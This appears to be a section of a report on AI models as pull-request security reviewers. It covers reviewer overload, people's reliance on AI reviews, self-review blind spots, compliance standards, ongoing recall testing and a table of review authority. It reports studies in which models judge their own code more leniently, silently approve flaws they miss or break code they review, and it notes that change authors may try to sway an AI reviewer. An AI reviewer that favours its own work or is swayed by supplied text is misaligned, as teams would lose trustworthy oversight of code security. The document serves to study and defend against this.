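### The replies on missed flaws and shared blind spots

Monperrus accepts that a model may silently approve a flaw it does not understand, and proposes that several independent agents must all approve a change before it merges, so any one of them can block it. This rule adds false blocks and cannot catch flaws that every agent misses. SecPRBench had far more of these shared misses than chance would explain.

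Another proposal is to have agents abstain when they are unsure and let a person decide. This works only if the model's output shows its uncertainty. In SecPRBench, models that missed a flaw usually reported a different problem, while at Airbnb they usually reported nothing. A rule that passed uncertain cases to a person would therefore probably have missed many of these flaws.

Monperrus recommends a specialised security reviewer to reduce shared blind spots when one family of models both writes and reviews the code. But SecPRBench included two security harnesses, and one raised its model's recall while the other lowered it, so a product sold as specialised still needs to be tested.

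Monperrus also describes agents' reviews as deterministic, meaning the same change always gets the same result, but some verdicts changed when Chen and colleagues repeated their reviews.

None of this shows that people would have caught what the models missed. The evidence against relying on AI reviewers alone is fairly strong, but so is the evidence that many human reviews have become superficial.

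### More changes than people can read

According to GitHub figures that Chen and colleagues cite, monthly commits rose from 1.4 billion in April 2026 to 2.9 billion in August, and merged pull requests approached 130 million a month. Many of those commits probably belong to personal projects that nobody reviews, so the figures measure growth in code better than the load on reviewers.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured the load on reviewers at one mid-sized software company. The study covers 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. By April 2026, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored. The volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the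 number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to read.

The company coped mainly by having AI review pull requests. The share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%. Human reviews also became less likely to include comments. The share of pull requests with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%, while the share that people approved without comment stayed near 50%. People may have read some of those changes carefully before approving them, but the records cannot show this.

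Quality did not visibly collapse. The share of pull requests that undid earlier work fell slightly, and authors were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature in the next 14 days. He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and incidents. The measures are even weaker for security, because vulnerabilities often stay hidden for much longer than two weeks, and the pac4j flaw described earlier lasted almost five years.

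A team under this pressure will stop reading some of its code even if it never decides to, and planning for this is better than leaving the choice to tired reviewers. He and colleagues advise companies to choose in advance which pull requests may merge without human review, and to keep track of the code that people no longer read.

Adding an AI reviewer may not relieve the pressure on human reviewers. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026) interviewed 24 developers and surveyed 2,590 at a large software company for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*. Most respondents who used AI for review thought it had made their reviews faster and better. But AI users reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of reviews than non-users did, perhaps because the people with the longest queues turn to AI first.

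### What people do after an AI has reviewed the code

A human approval after an AI review is most useful if the person looks for flaws independently. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024) tested this with 29 professional developers, who reviewed small Java and Python programs containing defects the researchers had inserted. Some reviews started from nothing, some from a GPT-4 review, and some from a complete list of the inserted defects that the developers believed an AI had written.

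Developers kept 89% of the issues they were given. With GPT-4's review, they found a median of 50% of the inserted defects, the same as developers working alone, although GPT-4 had pointed out 42% on average. If they had searched as well as they would have alone and added GPT-4's findings, they would have found about 71%, assuming that people and GPT-4 missed defects independently. They mostly looked where GPT-4 had flagged issues, and their comments covered 371 different lines, compared with 484 for the developers who worked alone.

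Starting from GPT-4's comments also saved no time. Those reviews took an average of 56 minutes, compared with 42 for manual ones, though the difference could be chance. The experiment was small, GPT-4 is old, and the defects were general quality problems, not vulnerabilities. A current AI reviewer would give people a better starting list, but they could also trust it more and not look for the flaws it left out.

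The researchers recommend showing people the AI review only after they have finished their own. This takes longer, so a team might do this only for login code and other sensitive changes.

Reviewers also seem to grow more lenient with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from AI coding agents on GitHub in 2025. They approved 27.9% of the pull requests in the first tenth of their reviews and 42.4% in the last tenth. Comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, with the largest drop among reviewers whose approval rates rose sharply and little change among those whose approval rates stayed about the same. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers had not become more lenient toward all code.

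Yu and colleagues think habit explains this better than well-founded trust, but they did not measure whether the agents' code improved. If it did, approving more of it with fewer comments was partly reasonable. They also studied code written by AI rather than code reviewed by AI. People may become used to clean AI reviews in the same way, but nobody seems to have followed reviewers long enough to find out.

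Beliefs about AI can also change what people look for. In the eye-tracking study *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), people reviewed code labelled as written by a language model in much the same way as other code. But those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors in it, a category that includes missing permission checks, and paid more attention to style and consistency.

The opposite danger is that people ignore a reviewer that raises too many false alarms. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 89% of respondents had checked whether AI comments were valid, 56% had dismissed or flagged unhelpful ones, and only 4% mostly ignored them. Respondents may have overstated how careful they were, and only about 9% of those invited took part. Zhong and colleagues measured behaviour instead, and found that developers adopted 16.6% of AI agents' code suggestions, compared with 56.5% of human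 reviewers' suggestions. Some of that gap must come from worse suggestions, so it does not prove that developers were ignoring good ones.

No experiment seems to have measured how changing an AI reviewer's false-alarm rate affects the number of real vulnerabilities people dismiss. A team can look for this effect in its own records. If developers act on fewer findings each month while a security engineer's spot checks show the findings are as accurate as before, developers have started to ignore them.

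### When the same model writes and reviews the code

An AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the AI that wrote the code, especially if both use the same model. *Broken by Default* (2026) provides the most direct security measurement. The researchers used Z3, a program that checks logical statements, to prove that 89 pieces of AI-written code were vulnerable, then asked the model that had written each piece to review it. The models recognised 70 of the 89 (78.7%) as vulnerable, so having a model review its own code can still be useful. The experiment did not give the same code to other models, so it does not show whether a different reviewer would have caught the remaining 19.

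The risk varies a lot between models. In *Articulate but Wrong* (2026), models modernised old code and then judged whether it still behaved the same. They wrongly approved 83 of the 262 rewrites that had changed the code's behaviour. Five models missed almost none of their own errors, and five missed between 20% and 100%. A model that made many errors was not necessarily bad at finding them.

Models are also more lenient toward work they attribute to themselves. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that they judged such actions to be safer and more correct, especially just after producing them. An AI reviewer should therefore start in a fresh session, without the conversation that produced the code.

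*Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared same-model and different-model review. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 each wrote solutions to 116 programming problems. A reviewer then read each solution, without running it, and returned either the original or a corrected version. The table shows how many of the final programs passed the hidden tests.

| Author | No review | Reviewed by Claude Opus 4.7 | Reviewed by GPT-5.5 |
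|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.4% | 91.4% | 82.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.6% | 89.7% | 84.5% |

GPT-5.5 improved its own programs when it reviewed them, but Claude did not improve its own. When GPT-5.5 reviewed Claude's programs, it repaired three and broke 13, so review by another company's model made the results worse. The tasks were programming puzzles, and the reviewers rewrote the code, which a merge gate does not do. Still, a reviewer's ability seems to matter at least as much as its independence.

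*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reached a similar result with 150 errors planted in code, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. Two separate reviews by Claude found 42.7% of the errors, while one by Claude and one by a different model found 56.7%. But the mixed pair was not clearly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, the strongest outside model, so the gain may have come from GPT-5.4's ability. Some of the records are incomplete. Because the errors were planted, the test is also weak evidence of whether Claude overlooks mistakes it makes naturally.

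No published test appears to compare how well a model finds real vulnerabilities it wrote itself with how well a different model finds them. Until one does, a team whose developers use AI agents should record which model wrote each change and calculate recall separately for changes written by the reviewer's own model. If recall is lower for those changes than for others, the team can give them to a different reviewer of similar or better ability, or have a person read them.

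### Standards that require a second reviewer

According to Newman and colleagues, guidelines from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security advice, and the Debian operating-system project require human review of every pull request, so an AI's approval alone is not enough to merge a change.

Three widely used standards differ on what people must oversee. The highest level of source-code requirements in SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, calls for two trusted people to agree to each change. On an ordinary reading, Copilot's approval would not meet that rule, because the author would be the only person agreeing to the change.

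The US standards agency NIST is more flexible. The 2022 version of its Secure Software Development Framework lets an organisation choose code review, which it defines as a person looking at the code, or code analysis with tools, or both. An AI review counts as analysis under these definitions. The framework does not require a second person's approval, but a company that has promised code review in this sense still needs a person to look at the code.

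PCI DSS, the security standard for businesses that handle payment cards, requires a review of custom software before release. Under version 4.0, if the review is manual, someone who knows secure coding and did not write the code must do it, and management must approve the result. An automated review may satisfy the general requirement, but it cannot replace the second person in a manual review.

Standards change, and an assessor may read them more strictly or loosely than this. A team should get a written answer from its assessor about the version in force before counting an AI's approval as evidence of compliance. GitHub's records show that a change was approved, but the team also needs a way to show an auditor which approvals came from people.

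### Supervising the reviewer in service

Tests before launch show how the reviewer performed on old changes. After launch, every vulnerability that reaches users gives the team more evidence about its performance. Someone should trace the flaw to the pull request that introduced it, as Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri did, and read the record of that review. The record must include the model's version, its instructions, the files it read, its findings, its verdict and the names of any people who approved the change.

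The repair depends on what went wrong. If the reviewer skipped the file, the team should change the path filters. If it described the flaw but let the change through, the team should fix the blocking rule. If it blocked the change for another reason and passed the next version, the team should require a full second review. If it read the code and found nothing, the team should add the case to the recall test and consider whether other changes of that kind need a human reader.

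Escaped vulnerabilities may take years to surface, so the team also needs an earlier warning. It can insert known flaws into a test copy of the repository, from which nothing can reach users, and have the live reviewer examine them. Suppose the team draws 40 flaws at random from a larger collection each month, the reviewer normally catches 75%, and 24 or fewer catches trigger an investigation. If the reviewer's catch rate hasn't changed, the test will trigger an investigation about 3% of the time. If the rate has fallen to 50%, the test will trigger one about 92% of the time. But if the rate has fallen only to 65%, that figure is about 30%, so the team should also combine results over several months.

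A team can also use the test copy to measure how well people review, by giving engineers a vulnerable change along with an AI review that missed the flaw and counting how many find it. The engineers should know that such exercises take place, but not which changes are part of one. If almost nobody finds the flaws, human approval adds little beyond the AI review, and the team should give people fewer changes to read or let them read each change before they see the AI review.

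A security engineer should check a sample from the log of overridden blocks every month. If people are overriding more blocks and most of those blocks were wrong, the AI reviewer has become too strict. An increase in overrides of correct blocks means that people have stopped taking the AI reviewer seriously or are under too much pressure to merge. For approvals, Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers and having a second person look into long unbroken runs of approvals by one person.

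The team should repeat both the recall test and the test on sound fixes after every model update and whenever it changes the instructions, the harness or the effort setting. Developers may not notice a drop in recall if the comments improve, as they did when Claude Code moved to Opus 4.8. The new version's approvals should not count until it passes. Some vendors may switch models without notice, which is another reason to record the version with each review and to retest the reviewer on the inserted flaws on a fixed schedule.

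### Why an audit of approved changes can look clean

A team could instead pick some approved changes at random and have a security engineer read them. This is worth doing, but vulnerable changes are so rare that a clean result means little. In the earlier example, the standard setting let through five vulnerable changes out of 1,000, so take that as the rate among a large number of approved changes. The chance that an audit of 300 finds none is

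(1 − 0.005)³⁰⁰ = 0.995³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.22, or 22%.

That assumes the engineer recognises every flaw she reads. If she recognises half, the chance of finding no flaws rises to 47%. The table shows how many changes she would have to audit for a 95% chance of finding at least one flaw.

| Vulnerable among approved changes | Audits needed if she recognises every flaw | Audits needed if she recognises half |
|---|---|---|
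| 5 in 1,000 | 598 | 1,197 |
| 25 in 1,000 | 119 | 239 |

Even if the engineer auditing the AI reviewer catches every error, finding none in 300 changes only makes an error rate above about 10 in 1,000 unlikely. At half an hour per change, the audit takes 150 hours.

The team will find more vulnerable changes with the same number of audits if it audits risky changes more heavily. Suppose a tenth of the approved changes touch logins, permissions or payments, and they contain half of the vulnerable ones. The rate among them is then 25 in 1,000, so 119 audits are enough instead of 598. The team should still audit a few of the other changes, since it may be wrong about which ones are risky.

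Audits and inserted flaws cannot replace each other, because audits find failures that the team did not think to test for, while inserted flaws show quickly whether recall has dropped.

### Matching authority to the type of change

The simplest choice is to let the AI reviewer comment on changes but not approve or block them. *Copilot Code Reviews*, the UK Ministry of Justice's guidance for its staff identity service, treats Copilot's comments as advisory and keeps the existing approval process for every pull request. People still have to read every change themselves.

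A good AI reviewer is often better used to block changes than to approve them. It can stop flaws that a tired person would approve, and a person can override it when it is wrong. Letting its approval count removes a human reader, so teams should do this only where a missed flaw would do little harm. Even then, they should first test the reviewer on their own code changes and decide how many missed flaws they can accept.

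The gate should classify a change by the files it touches and the code it affects, not by its title. File paths alone will misclassify some changes, because a small edit to a shared function may affect the login page, so any developer should be able to ask for a human review. If a change fits several rows of the table below, the team should apply the row that requires the most human oversight. A hostile author may try to sway the AI reviewer, so text supplied with a change must never count as evidence that the change is safe.

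| Type of change | AI reviewer's authority | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| User guides and other text that neither runs nor instructs a tool | Approval that counts | Audit a small random sample |
| Internal tools with no sensitive data and no access to important systems | Approval that counts, if the team's own tests support it | Audit a larger sample |
| Ordinary features that outsiders can reach, such as the shop's search page | Check that blocks | Someone other than the author approves |
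| Logins, permissions, payments and encryption | Check that blocks, at the strict setting | A security engineer reads the change before seeing the AI review, then approves |
| Build and deployment scripts, merge rules and the AI reviewer's own instructions | Check that blocks | The person responsible for that system approves |
| Updates to outside packages | Comments only, unless tests show that the reviewer reads the files involved | Someone checks the new version and runs a package scanner |
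| Confirmed security fixes | Check that blocks, at the standard setting | A security engineer tests the fix and can override the block |
| Code for which a contract or standard requires a second person | Check that blocks | A second person approves, whatever the AI concluded |
| Changes that the AI reviewer read only in part | Comments only | Someone reads the whole change |
| Any change while a new or updated reviewer is on trial | Check that never blocks | People review as they would without it |
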